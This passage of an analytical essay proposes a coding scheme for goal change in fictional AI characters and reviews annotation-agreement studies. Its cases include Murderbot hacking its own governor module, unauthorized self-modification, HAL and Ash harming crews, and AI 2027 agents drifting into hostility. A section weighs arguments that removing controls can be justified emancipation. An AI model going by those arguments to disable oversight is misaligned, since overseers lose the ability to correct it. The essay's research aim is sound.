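He also needs the surgeon, itself a robot, to bend the rules. It refuses at first because it must not inflict damage. "On a human being, you must not," Andrew replies, in an exchange the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson quotes in *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, and he adds that he is a robot too. The First Law therefore doesn't protect him. Yet when he orders the surgeon to operate, it obeys under the Second Law because he looks enough like a man to give it orders.

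Andrew argues that the operation doesn't violate the Third Law either, because the death of his aspirations would be worse than the death of his body. This is reinterpretation, much like Calvin's argument about the First Law. Anderson considers it a creative way of following the Laws and evidence that Andrew acts by choice and not just by programming. But it could equally be an excuse, since Andrew reads a law against self-destruction as permission to die.

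Andrew's life mostly benefits people, who get his artificial organs, but its effects on other robots are mixed. His family's campaign leads to a law against ordering robots to harm themselves, but his manufacturer, frightened by his independence, starts controlling its robots from central brains to prevent another Andrew. Liptak's *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, a recent rereading of the story, attributes the redesign to the company's fear that public distrust would hurt its profits.

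Andrew does worst on the earlier-self test. Each version of him would probably approve of the next, such as the servant of the artist and the artist of the free robot, but the first would not approve of the last. Approval at each step isn't enough, because many small changes can add up to almost anything. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* also changes by small steps, and becomes something that the freshly aligned assistant would have rejected. The coder should therefore compare the first version directly with the last.

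Andrew passes the process test for most of his life, because his choices come from nearly two centuries of reading, work and argument. The operation that makes him mortal is a more doubtful case. He chooses it freely in one sense, but only because prejudiced legislators won't accept an immortal as human. The company's director of research had already told him, "You've gone downhill from the moment you opted to become organic." Asimov gives that opinion to a minor character and ends with Andrew's triumph, so the story's framing favours reading the change as growth. A coder could still doubt that accepting death to satisfy other people's fears is an improvement.

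| Question or test | Murderbot, in the series | Andrew, in the 1976 story |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | Cannot be determined; its assignment was to guard clients | To serve the Martin family |
| 2. What are they at the end? | To live as it likes and protect the people it cares about | To be human, even at the cost of his life |
| 3. What caused the difference? | Experience, after self-modification removed a constraint | Experience and aspiration; the later self-modification serves the new goal |
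| Process test | Mostly passes, though it hacked the module with a damaged memory | Passes until the operation, which he accepts under social pressure |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | By the three below | By the three below |
| Results test | Passes, with some risk to others | Passes for people; mixed for robots |
| Authorization test | Fails; the scientists approve later | Passes for freedom; extracted by threat for the android body; absent for the operation |
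| Earlier-self test | Passes for the hack; cannot be determined for its attachments | Fails for the operation |
| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With sympathy, although Murderbot mocks itself | With admiration |
| 6. Which passages support each answer? | The opening page; the mine rescue; the return to the mine | The court case; the exchange with the surgeon; the final declaration |

### Kind outcomes without permission

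Coders could agree on every entry in Murderbot's column and still disagree about the final label. Some would code any unauthorized removal of a control as misalignment, even if the outcome was good. Controls exist for cases where the AI's judgement is wrong, and an AI with bad judgement will struggle to recognise those cases. At the moment of the hack, nobody could have known that Murderbot would choose to watch television rather than kill people, so a label based on the outcome would depend partly on luck.

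The coder also has to rely on Murderbot's own account of its motives, because Murderbot is the only narrator. Slocombe and Dennis find it unreliable about its own thinking, though it usually makes itself sound worse than it is. They also observe that a constraint is not very effective if an AI can choose to remove it. A codebook that made an exception for AIs with good intentions would have the same weakness, since most AIs that remove their controls believe they have good reasons.

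Others object that this rule labels stories of emancipation as failures. Anderson reads "The Bicentennial Man" as a deliberate reminder of how African Americans had to fight for their freedom, and argues that it is immoral to make a being like Andrew obey the Three Laws. Slocombe and Dennis describe the constructs in Murderbot's world as implicitly enslaved cyborgs. If these readings are right, the company's refusal to authorize the hack should carry no more moral weight than a slaveholder's refusal to permit an escape.

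Murderbot also had no safe way to ask permission. Andrew could petition for his freedom because he had an affectionate family, an income and eventually a law firm. His manufacturer then made sure that later robots would not develop as he had. A rule that approves only of characters who ask permission would favour those with kind owners. It would also condemn an AI for not asking, even if its owner would have punished it for doing so.

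Coders can resolve part of this dispute by stating the standard in the label. Anyone can agree that Murderbot is "misaligned with the company's intentions" without thinking that the company deserved obedience. The rest of the dispute is about whether the people an AI answers to have a legitimate claim on it. That depends on whether the story presents the AI as a person, which both of these stories do at length. In every case, a coder can record as fact that a control was removed and who objected, then apply the other tests to decide whether the character grew.

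Anyone who needs a single label has to choose it based on its purpose. People selecting stories to teach a model to accept oversight have good reason to exclude Murderbot or treat it as a bad example, because developers can't check a real model's motives by reading its diary, as readers can with Murderbot. Anthropic, which asked for stories about AIs that embody its constitution, would face this problem with any likeable rogue AI. A scholar counting stories of liberation has equally good reason to include Murderbot.

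Andrew's operation is awkward for both sides. Under the strict rule, he counts as misaligned for evading a law that protected only himself. Those who read the story as emancipation have to count his death as liberation, even though he chose it because people wouldn't accept him otherwise.

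## A coding scheme drawn from the cases

Murderbot and Andrew Martin both change in ways that one reader can call growth and another can call misalignment. Most of the other characters are nearly as hard to label, and comparing them shows which facts the labels must distinguish. In the table, a dash means that nothing relevant changed, and the last column rates only the evidence for what changed.

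| Character | Initial state | What changed | Cause | Pace | Did the AI choose it? | Result by each standard | Framing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, *Alien* | Wants to deliver the organism | Nothing in the main goal | — | — | — | Company's intentions: aligned. Crew's interests: misaligned throughout | Disapproving | Strong |
| Colossus, 1970 film | Wants to prevent war | Capability; probably not goals | Merger with Guardian | Not shown | Yes | Letter of its task: arguably aligned. Makers' intentions: misaligned | Disapproving | Moderate |
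| Ava, *Ex Machina* | Wants to get out | Nothing, as far as the escape goes | — | — | — | Nathan's intentions: misaligned once she kills. Caleb's interests: misaligned | Withheld | Moderate |
| HAL, 1968 film | Wants to complete the mission | Cannot be determined | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Crew's interests: misaligned by the killings | Divided | Weak |
| HAL, 1968 novel | Wants to complete the mission and report truthfully | Capability: he can no longer obey all his orders | Conflict between instructions | Continuous | No, nobody did | Crew's interests: misaligned. Superiors' intentions: arguable | Sympathetic | Strong |
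| The Machines, "The Evitable Conflict" | Want to protect people | Interpretation, if anything | Reasoning | Not shown | Not shown | Humanity's interests: aligned, if Calvin is right. The Society's interests: misaligned | Approving | Weak |
| Giskard, *Robots and Empire* | Wants to protect individual people | Interpretation; one goal added | Reasoning | Continuous | Yes | Humanity's interests: depends on his prediction. Interests of people on Earth: misaligned by the end | Sympathetic | Strong for interpretation, moderate for goals |
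| VIKI, 2004 film | Probably wants to protect individual people | Interpretation | Reasoning | Not shown | Not shown | Lanning's intentions and the public's interests: misaligned | Disapproving | Moderate |
| Golem XIV | Cannot be determined | Capability; goals cannot be determined | Development, then self-modification | Staged | Partly | Pentagon's intentions: misaligned. Public's interests: arguably aligned | Divided | Weak for goals |
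| Agent-3, *AI 2027* | Wants to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant | Interpretation and goals | Development | Continuous | No, nobody did | The Spec: aligned, then misaligned | Disapproving | Strong |
| Agent-4, *AI 2027* | Has Agent-3's goals | Goals | Development | Continuous | No, nobody did | The Spec: misaligned throughout, and later hostile | Disapproving | Strong |
| Agent-5, race ending | Wants to make the world safe for Agent-4 | Capability | Self-modification | Not shown | Yes | Agent-4's intentions: aligned. Humanity's interests: misaligned throughout | Disapproving | Moderate |
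| SHODAN, 1994 game | Cannot be determined | Constraints; goals cannot be determined | Outside tampering | Sudden | No, Diego did | Crew's interests: misaligned after the hack | Disapproving | Strong for constraints |
| Durandal, *Marathon* | Cannot be determined | Capability; probably goals | Disputed | Staged | Disputed | Crew's interests: misaligned when he attracts the Pfhor. Interests of the S'pht: arguably aligned by the end | Divided | Weak |
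| Murderbot, series | Cannot be determined | Constraints; later, goals | Self-modification; later, experience | Sudden; later, continuous | Yes; later, no | Company's intentions: misaligned. Clients' interests: aligned | Sympathetic | Strong for constraints, moderate for goals |
| Andrew Martin | Wants to serve his family | Goals | Experience | Staged | Mostly | Public's interests: aligned. Manufacturer's intentions: misaligned | Approving | Strong |

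Only Giskard, Agent-3, Agent-4, Murderbot and Andrew clearly acquire new goals. In the other cases, the goals stay the same, the AI reinterprets an instruction, or the work leaves the question open. The most common reason for doubt is a missing baseline. We know what Golem, SHODAN, Durandal and Murderbot were assigned to do, but not what they wanted before the change.

The evidence is best in works that report what the AI is thinking, such as Clarke's novel and the appendix to *AI 2027*. Ash and SHODAN are exceptions, because Ash can be coded from a written order and SHODAN can be partly coded from a single hack.

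Some characters match in several columns but differ in others. SHODAN and Murderbot both lose their constraints all at once, but someone else removes SHODAN's, while Murderbot removes its own and goes back to work. Giskard and VIKI reinterpret the same law by similar reasoning, but only VIKI is a villain. Every character in the table is misaligned by at least one standard, even Andrew, whose manufacturer redesigned its robots to prevent another like him.

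These characters are here because they are hard to label, so the counts are no guide to how often AIs in fiction change.

### The fields and their values

I found no published codebook for goal change in AI characters, so the scheme below is a proposal. Two existing schemes resemble parts of it. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the protagonists of short stories into dynamic and static characters. A static character "remains fundamentally unchanged in outlook, behavior, or values". This distinction is too coarse for AI characters. Ash's behaviour, for example, changes abruptly, but his values hardly change.

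The other precedent is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which classifies AI risks by who causes them, whether they do so on purpose, and when. Each of these three fields has a level called "Other". In the field for who causes a risk, "Other" holds 21 per cent of the coded risks and covers both risks that arise between people and AI and risks whose source nobody specified. Readers can't tell from the totals how many risks are of each kind. A codebook for characters should code the two separately.

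| Field | What the coder records | Permitted values | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The character and the stretch of text | Scene, document, work or series, with the version | A copy or successor gets its own record |
| Initial state | The AI's goals when it begins to operate | A few words naming the goal | An assignment is not yet a goal; later disclosures count |
| What changed | The part of the AI that differs | Goals, interpretation, constraints, capability, nothing | Allow several. A new belief or situation counts as "nothing", with a note |
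| Cause | What brought the change about | Self-modification, reasoning, experience, development, outside tampering, decay, mistreatment, conflict between instructions | "Development" means training or upgrades by the AI's makers. If the causes are disputed, list who proposes each |
| Pace | How the change happens in story time | Sudden, staged, continuous | Ignore the order in which the audience learns of it |
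| Choice | Who set out to bring the change about | The AI, someone else, nobody | Approving of a change afterwards is not choosing it |
| Reversal | Whether the AI regains its earlier state | Reversed, reversible, irreversible | Ignore whether anyone repairs the harm |
| Result | How the AI measures up to a named standard, at the outset and at the end | Aligned, misaligned, mixed | One line per standard, with no total |
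| Framing | How the narration judges the change | Approving, sympathetic, divided, disapproving, withheld | A character's opinion counts only if the narration backs it |
| Evidence | How well the text supports "what changed" | Strong, moderate, weak | "Strong" requires that no passage supports a rival reading; "weak" means that a rival reading is about as good |

Every field also allows "unstated", in the two forms used so far. The coder enters "not shown" when the story leaves a gap. When the story supports two incompatible readings, the coder enters "cannot be determined" and writes down both. If nothing changed, the coder marks cause, pace, choice and reversal "not applicable".

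Both forms need conditions of their own, because a fallback that means "none of the above" works badly. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, audited a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, with "Other" for events that didn't fit elsewhere. A language model following the codebook recognised only 42 per cent of the "Other" reports and labelled another 30 per cent as assassinations, partly because the entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li rewrote "Other" to cover only reports with too little information about perpetrator and target, or events outside every other type. They also limited assassination to deliberately targeted victims. On fresh reports, the model's F1 score for "Other", which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its picks that are right, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

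Every value needs a supporting passage, including the unstated ones. For "not shown", the coder cites the scenes on either side of the gap. For "nothing", the coder cites the later act and the early evidence that the AI would have done the same then.

The table is too brief to code from. MacQueen, McLellan–Lemal and Kay describe features of a codebook that can improve agreement within a team, and a reader's notes on their work, *Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, list six parts for each entry. The entry for "interpretation" might read as follows:

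- **Code:** interpretation
- **Brief definition:** same instruction, new reading
- **Full definition:** The wording of an instruction stays the same while the AI changes what it takes the wording to require.
- **When to use:** The work gives the instruction, at least in substance, and shows or reports both readings.
- **When not to use:** Somebody edits the instruction. The AI makes a mistake that serves no purpose. The AI refuses an order that its instructions always told it to refuse.
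- **Examples:** VIKI and the Three Laws. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" don't qualify, because engineers cut a clause from their First Law.

The last two exclusions come from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched for reports of real AI systems deceiving people. Its instructions exclude both false statements that serve no goal and refusals that the developer intended. These are easy to mistake for a change of character in fiction too.

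Such detail is tedious to write, but coders can't apply a rule that isn't written down. Tai and Li mention a codebook for politicians' statements. Trained coders using it reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, while outsiders using the published text reached about 0.43. Language models may need different wording from people. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models annotated better with codebooks that other models had revised, using targeted expert input, than with one that experts had spent months revising. Using separate wordings for people and models does no harm if the fields and values are identical.

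Coders can mostly derive terms such as "goal drift" and "initial misalignment" from the record. They never have to choose between "drift" and "growth", because "drift" depends on the entry under "choice" and "growth" depends on the result.

### The order of decisions

1. **Fix the unit.** Name the work, the version and the character. Check who did what, because coders and models both attribute actions to the wrong character, especially, as *LLM_annotate* (2026) warns, when characters change names or disguise themselves.
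2. **Rule out a reveal.** Apply the same-situation test to the act that looks like a turn. If the test finds no change of goal, enter "nothing" unless some other part of the AI changed.
3. **Establish what changed.** Look separately for changes in goals, interpretation, constraints and capability.
4. **Code the cause,** along with pace, choice and reversal. If a character changes twice, as Murderbot does, fill in these fields for each change.
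5. **Judge the result.** Only now ask about misalignment or growth, once for each standard, using the four tests for growth where they apply. Record the framing separately, if possible before the judgement, so that a sympathetic narrator doesn't influence it.

The judgement comes last because it is the easiest step to get wrong from memory. A coder who first decides that VIKI is misaligned will be tempted to find a corrupted goal to explain the misalignment.

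Studies of other kinds of text give some support for settling the broad question first. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation and then which of three types it was, and they agreed much less on the type. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) found that annotators of tweets agreed far more often on a specific technique when they already agreed on the broad category. This doesn't prove that the order helped, because some tweets may have been easier at both levels. But it suggests comparing coders' answers about cause only where they agree on what changed, since one disagreement would otherwise count several times.

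### Giskard's record

Giskard is a good test of the sequence because readers can defend at least three labels for him: no real change of goal, a new goal, and growth.

The unit of coding is the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, so Daneel's doubts in a later book don't count. Daneel and Giskard work out the Zeroth Law together, but Daneel formulates it and does most of the arguing, while Giskard acts on it. Daneel therefore needs a separate record, and his enthusiasm shouldn't count as evidence about Giskard.

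Giskard's attack on Amadiro's mind looks like a turn. It is more than a reveal, because the early Giskard would not have done it.

Interpretation and goals both changed. The robots' own version of the First Law has also gained an exception, but it seems wrong to record the law as lost under "constraints" when breaking it still kills the robot who breaks it.

The cause is reasoning. Pace is harder to code. Giskard's conduct towards Amadiro changes in a single scene, but the conversations that make the scene possible take up much of the novel, which favours "continuous". He also chose the change, though reluctantly, since he had once told Daneel to stop pursuing the idea.

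| Field | Value | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Giskard in *Robots and Empire*, the complete novel | — |
| Initial state | To protect individual people | His early inability to act against Amadiro |
| What changed | Interpretation; goals | The talks with Daneel; the attack on Amadiro's mind |
| Cause | Reasoning, prompted by Daneel and by Baley's last words | Daneel's account of the tapestry |
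| Pace | Continuous | The talks with Daneel |
| Choice | The AI | His warning to Daneel; his later decision to act |
| Reversal | Not shown | He dies soon after acting |
| Result: the First Law as written | Aligned, then misaligned | The attack; his decision to let Mandamus proceed |
| Result: interests of people on Earth | Aligned, then misaligned | The same decision |
| Result: humanity's interests | Aligned, then cannot be determined: settling the galaxy may save humanity, or the loss of Earth may be for nothing | His reasons for letting Mandamus proceed; his doubt |
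| Authorization test | Fails | Nobody on Earth knows of the decision |
| Earlier-self test | Fails | His warning to Daneel |
| Process test | Passes | The talks with Daneel |
| Framing | Sympathetic | His death |
| Evidence | Strong for interpretation, moderate for goals | The talks; his death under the First Law |

The results test has no separate line because the lines on Earth and humanity already cover it. A coder could instead enter "cannot be determined" for the earlier-self test, arguing that Giskard stopped Daneel out of fear and not because he rejected the idea.

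Readers who admire Giskard and readers appalled by him could agree on nearly all of this record. They would still disagree about whether humanity's future justifies what happens to Earth, which is an ethical question that better coding instructions wouldn't settle.

### Several fields or one label

Separate fields are more informative than a single label of "aligned" or "misaligned". Without a stated standard, every character in the comparison table could be misaligned, so the label would hardly distinguish them. Adding one standard can give strange results. If the standard is the intentions of whoever the AI works for, Ash is aligned and Murderbot is not, even though Ash tries to kill a colleague and Murderbot saves its clients. A single label also hides why coders disagree. Two coders who disagree about HAL may be thinking of different versions, causes or standards, and only separate fields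 would show which.

The main objection to extra fields is that they take time and produce more disagreement. Coding narrative is already a lot of work. Brei and colleagues used a language model to code most of their stories because the task requires literary expertise and there was so much text. Their model also did best when it answered one question at a time, so ten fields could mean ten passes over each story.

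Disagreement adds up in a similar way. If two coders agree on each of eight fields 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent across fields, their complete records will match only 43 per cent of the time. Fine distinctions are hard even for professionals. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers chose among the closely related senses that a dictionary-like database lists for a word, and all three agreed on only 35.5 per cent of the items.

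Some of the apparent advantage of coarse labels is arithmetic, however. Suppose one coder attributes Durandal's change to tampering and another to mistreatment. If the codebook merges those two labels, the coders agree, even though they still interpret the change differently. Merging can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) proves this for its own measure of overlap and concludes that better agreement after a merger is not evidence for merging. It labelled the steps AI agents take when they use software tools. Agreement was 0.982 with 24 labels and 0.986 with eight, and it would also be 0.986 if every step had the same label.

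Coders are also more likely to agree by chance under the coarse scheme. Merging senses cut the lexicographers' options from an average of 7.7 per item to 4.2, and the agreement expected from guessing rose from 0.21 to 0.37.

A long list of values can also inflate a codebook's agreement score. In an example in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), three annotators could mark sentences with any of 31 kinds of bias, but they never used 20 of them. Simple agreement was 91 per cent with the unused kinds included, because leaving them unmarked counted as agreement, and 76 per cent without them. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each field and leave out values that nobody used.

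More detailed coding doesn't always lower agreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025) had experts check medical answers for correctness, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Checking by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, but agreement rose from 0.74 to about 0.9. Checking only three sentences kept the agreement and brought the time back down. The study split the text into smaller pieces rather than asking more questions about it, so it is better evidence for using short supporting passages than for using ten fields.

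The objection that coding takes too much work is the stronger one, and it is probably decisive for millions of web pages, since nobody will fill in a complete record for each. Recording several fields is worth the effort for a smaller collection that more than one group will use, because researchers can merge detailed values later but can't recover a distinction that nobody recorded. The order of decisions also saves work, since coders can skip the questions about cause, pace, choice and reversal if nothing changed in the story.

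### Collapsing the record for different users

Merging categories is reasonable when the purpose is clear. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026) used language models to classify the leisure activities of Karelians displaced from their homes. It merged "small group" and "large group" into "social" and simplified two other questions in the same way. The F1 score rose from 73.7 to 76.8 per cent, but the data no longer distinguished small-group activities, such as a card game, from large-group ones, such as a choir.

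| User | Rule | What the collapse loses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filtering training text | Remove a document if its AI is misaligned at any point, by one named standard | Whether the AI improves, why it changed, and how the narration judges it |
| Someone selecting good examples | Keep a story if its AI ends up aligned by every chosen standard, passes the authorization test and has strong evidence | Justified disobedience, and stories with ambiguous motives |
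| A literary scholar | Group stories by what changed, who chose it and the framing | Who gets hurt, and by whose standard |

Which stories the filter removes depends almost entirely on the standard used to assess the AI. If the standard is the interests of the people around the AI, the filter removes *Alien* and probably keeps *Golem XIV*. If it is the intentions of whoever the AI works for, the filter removes *Golem XIV* and would keep *Alien* if Ash were the film's only AI. Either standard is more discriminating than a keyword filter, which removes a story for naming HAL. But both exclude *Terminator 2* if they include what the machine was built to do before the rebels reprogrammed it. A filter based only on a story's ending would keep *Terminator 2*, but it would also keep any story in which an AI kills people and then apologises.

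The rule for selecting examples is so strict that no character in the comparison table passes. Murderbot and Andrew fail on authorization, and Golem won't do its job. The restored HAL of *2010* is the best candidate, but some people would reject him because of his history. The strict rule may still make sense for training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding them only in the last tenth of a model's initial training, so a developer may not need good examples throughout. Those documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, which is a reason to keep the passages cited under "cause" when dropping other fields.

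None of the ten fields records how dramatic a story is, and someone selecting examples may need to add a field for this. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that in unfamiliar tests Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and falls back on what it learned earlier about AI assistants. If that is right, a collection of stories about calm, helpful robots might leave out the situations where examples would help a model most.

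Literary scholars can use much simpler categories, such as unmasking (nothing changed), fall, restoration and emancipation. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) treats science fiction mainly as drama, and a scholar who does the same may not care whether Andrew met his manufacturer's specifications. Murderbot and Andrew would both count as cases of emancipation. So would Durandal, if the scholar accepts his own account of himself, but the data would then omit the colonists he exposed to slavers.

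Whatever the purpose, the collapsed label should name its standard, as in "misaligned with the crew's interests", and the full record should stay available. The rule must also cover cases coded "unstated". A cautious filter can treat them as misaligned, and someone selecting examples can reject them, but a scholar should keep them as a separate category, since a work like *2001* may leave its AI unexplained on purpose.

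## How reliably people and language models can code character change

Nobody has tested the ten-field scheme, so it is unknown how often two coders would produce the same record for HAL or Giskard. But researchers have measured how well people and language models agree on simpler questions, such as whether a story's main character changes. Their results suggest which parts of the scheme will be hard to code, and how a pilot study could test whether they are.

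### Agreement and chance

Two coders who label stories at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders read 100 stories and record whether the AI in each one changes:

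| | Second coder: changed | Second coder: not changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: changed | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| First coder: not changed | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 75 of the 100 stories. If they had assigned labels independently at the same rates, they would both have labelled about 53 per cent of the stories "changed" (0.72 × 0.73) and about 8 per cent "not changed" (0.28 × 0.27). Chance agreement is therefore about 0.60, and κ is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.37.

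The κ is low despite 75 per cent agreement because both coders said "changed" so often that they would frequently have agreed by chance. If each had said "changed" for half the stories, the same agreement would have given a κ of 0.5. They agreed much less often on "unchanged", which at least one coder chose for 40 stories but both chose for only 15.

The estimate from a sample of 100 stories is also very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.16 to 0.59, so a study of this size could hardly distinguish a bad codebook from a fairly good one.

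### Does the character change?

The best agreement so far comes from Brei and colleagues, whose dynamic and static categories resemble part of the scheme. They tested their method on 100 short stories, half from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and half written by GPT-4o-mini from the same prompts. Two trained students labelled each protagonist on eight pairs of traits, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement (κ) was 0.56 across all eight pairs and 0.84 for dynamic versus static, while the next highest pair reached 0.64.

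Language models coded this trait nearly as well as people did. Llama-70B achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 84.4 per cent against the settled labels, and GPT-4o-mini achieved 78.2. The human coders scored 87.1, although their own votes had helped decide the settled labels. Llama-70B did best when its prompt contained only the definitions. Adding example stories lowered its score to between 76 and 79.

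"Dynamic" covers more than a change of goals. Brei and colleagues found that language models write more dynamic characters than people do, and suspect this is because the characters' moods shift, for instance from sadness to joy. An AI hospital scheduler that starts out calm and ends up frightened could count as dynamic even if its goals never changed.

The label also doesn't show why a character changes. In one story that Brei and colleagues print as an example of a dynamic character, a man has barricaded himself in during an epidemic. An infected woman breaks in, and he feels compelled to protect her. He wonders whether a smell or "basic human empathy" draws him to her. Two coders could easily agree that he changes, even if one thinks the infection has corrupted him and the other thinks he has become kinder. If he were an AI character, the first reading would be value corruption and the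 second would be growth.

The study covered only protagonists, who are often the most fully described characters in a story. Coders will probably agree less about many of the AIs discussed here, including Ash and SHODAN, because they are antagonists whose thoughts the audience rarely learns.

An earlier attempt had much lower agreement. In *HEART-felt Narratives*, Shen, Mire and colleagues (2024) asked two experts to rate how much the narrator developed in 50 nonfiction personal stories, from 1 (no change) to 5 (a dramatic, life-altering change). In the codebook's examples, someone who watches birds in a park gets a 1, and someone who resolves to put family first, even if it means quitting a job and moving home, gets a 5. The experts' pairwise agreement was 72.5 per cent, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.29.

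The codebook counted cognitive, emotional, behavioural, spiritual, moral, bodily and social changes, so one expert might have given a high rating for a moral change while the other was thinking about the narrator's social life. However, it sensibly excluded changes that affect only a character's surroundings, much as coders using the proposed scheme enter "nothing" when only the AI's situation has changed.

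Shen and colleagues also compared models' ratings with the average of the two experts' ratings. Alpha was 0.44 for GPT-4 and 0.21 for the small Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' average better than the experts agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better judge than an expert, because averaging cancels out some individual quirks and so makes the average easier to match than either expert's ratings. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

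The two studies differ in too many ways to show why agreement was so much higher in one of them. The rating scale may be part of the reason. When Brei and colleagues had Llama-70B rate protagonists from 0 to 5 and then split the scale in the middle, its score on the dynamic trait was 56.1, down from 84.4 with a two-way prompt. But they also told the model not to explain its answer on the scale, while the two-way prompt asked for a short justification, so the scale may not account for the whole drop. For now, it seems safer to ask which part of an AI changed than how much it changed.

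### Accepting a proposed arc

Anyone coding character change in a novel has to describe each change as well as detect it. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *ARCANE*. They needed an account of how each character develops so that they could test whether language models playing fictional characters behave as those characters would at a given point in the story.

A language model reads the novel chapter by chapter in two separate passes. One pass, the event stream, picks out events that affect the character psychologically. The other, the state stream, describes what the character feels, believes, wants and intends in each chapter. The model proposes arcs from each stream, such as Harry Potter's movement from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them, and divides each arc into phases with chapter ranges and key moments. It then merges the arcs found in both streams and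 either keeps or drops those found in only one.

Coding events separately from character states helps researchers tell whether a language model missed an event or misread the character. This would also help with AI characters. In *System Shock*, the hack is an event, while SHODAN's aims before and after it are states. A coder who lists only events could code the removal of her constraints but might not notice that her original aims are missing.

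Three people judged whether each proposed arc from five books described a real change in the text. At least two of them accepted 205 of the 223 arcs. They agreed 77 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two coders, was only 0.04. This is an extreme case of the problem in the invented example. Because 86 per cent of all votes were "valid", the three coders would have agreed 76.1 per cent of the time by chance, almost as often as they actually did.

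Song and colleagues also report two coefficients, 0.70 and 0.54, that depend less on how common each label is, and they conclude that agreement was moderate to substantial. This seems to describe fairly how often the judges agreed. But the judges rejected so few arcs that the coefficients are weak evidence about their ability to recognise a bad one.

They also had a lot of help, because the page they worked from showed the proposed arc with its phases and key moments, a summary of the evidence, and the verdicts of three AI critics. Accepting an account like this is much easier than producing one. Their acceptance doesn't prove that they would have found the same arc on their own, that no other arc fits as well, or that the model found every important change. It also doesn't prove that the character changed, since 12 of the 205 accepted arcs are "flat", meaning that the character stays roughly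 where they started.

Researchers could check how well judges recognize accurate character arcs by mixing false arcs in with the real ones. A good false arc would keep the events of the story and change only the explanation. For example, it might claim that Daneel secretly reprogrammed Giskard, when in fact Daneel persuaded him. If judges accepted this version nearly as often as the true one, their approval would be weak evidence that an arc is accurate.

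### Turning probes into a same-situation test

Song and colleagues use the arcs to write probes, which put the same scenario to a character at every phase. In one probe, a former bully contacts Harry after ten years and asks for help. In the reference answers, Harry refuses in an early phase, hesitates in a middle one and agrees in a late one. One model writes these answers, each with an action and a thought, and another model scores role-playing systems against them.

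A researcher could use a language model to run something close to the same-situation test. The researcher would describe the situation in which the AI character seems to turn, give the model only the passages about the early character, and ask what the character would do, then repeat this with only the passages about the late character. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary, and whoever compares the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. Similar answers would be some evidence that the character's goals had stayed the same.

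The existing probes would need changes before they could be used as a same-situation test. Their designers start from a character's arc and look for a decision that the character would make differently in different phases. This makes sense for testing role-play, but a same-situation test can't assume that the decision would differ.

The order of the evidence matters too. Song and colleagues arrange phases by chapter and hide everything after the chapter in question. If a model were given *Alien* this way, the early evidence would show Ash as a quiet colleague with a few odd lapses, and the model would probably mistake Ripley's discovery of the secret order for a change in Ash. The test requires the evidence in the order that events happen to the characters, which narrative theorists call the fabula, as distinct from the order and manner in which the text presents them.

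The probes also prevent a character from knowing about later events, whereas the same-situation test gives the early AI the same knowledge and abilities as the late one. Otherwise, the two versions might answer differently only because they have different information. For example, the early Colossus would have to know about Guardian and be able to use the missiles, or we couldn't infer anything about its goals from its restraint.

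Even with these changes, the answers would still be a model's predictions about a character, which are far from perfect. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the arc up to the relevant chapter, its answers scored 62.4 out of 100, compared with 57.7 for the best alternative, a combination of chapter summaries and retrieved passages. Two other models did almost as well with only the arc's name and a label for the current phase as with the full description. This suggests that models may largely follow whatever label they receive. If so, a coder who tells a model that HAL is now "paranoid" will get paranoid answers, so the prompt should include passages from the work but not the coder's conclusions.

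A single scenario is also not enough. In 68.5 per cent of probes that reused a scene from the novel, the answers for at least one pair of neighbouring phases were hard to tell apart, compared with 22.8 per cent of probes that moved the scenario to a different era. In some situations almost anyone would do the same thing, so an AI with new goals may still act as it did before. The researcher should add invented situations in which the possible goals conflict. For example, the astronauts in *2001* might offer to leave HAL switched on if he abandons the mission, which would show whether he cares more about staying conscious or finishing the job.

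A model would readily answer that question, although the film gives little basis for an answer. The coder still has to decide whether the text supports the prediction. Song and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, in which three readers assessed 15 reference answers for Ron Weasley without seeing the arc behind them. Most of the readers found every answer defensible, although two incompatible answers can both be defensible.

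### Coding at scale

Language models make detailed coding much cheaper. In their survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) report that researchers can now prompt language models to extract and classify narrative features, with less need for large, expensive sets of labelled examples. This weakens the objection that coding ten fields is too much work.

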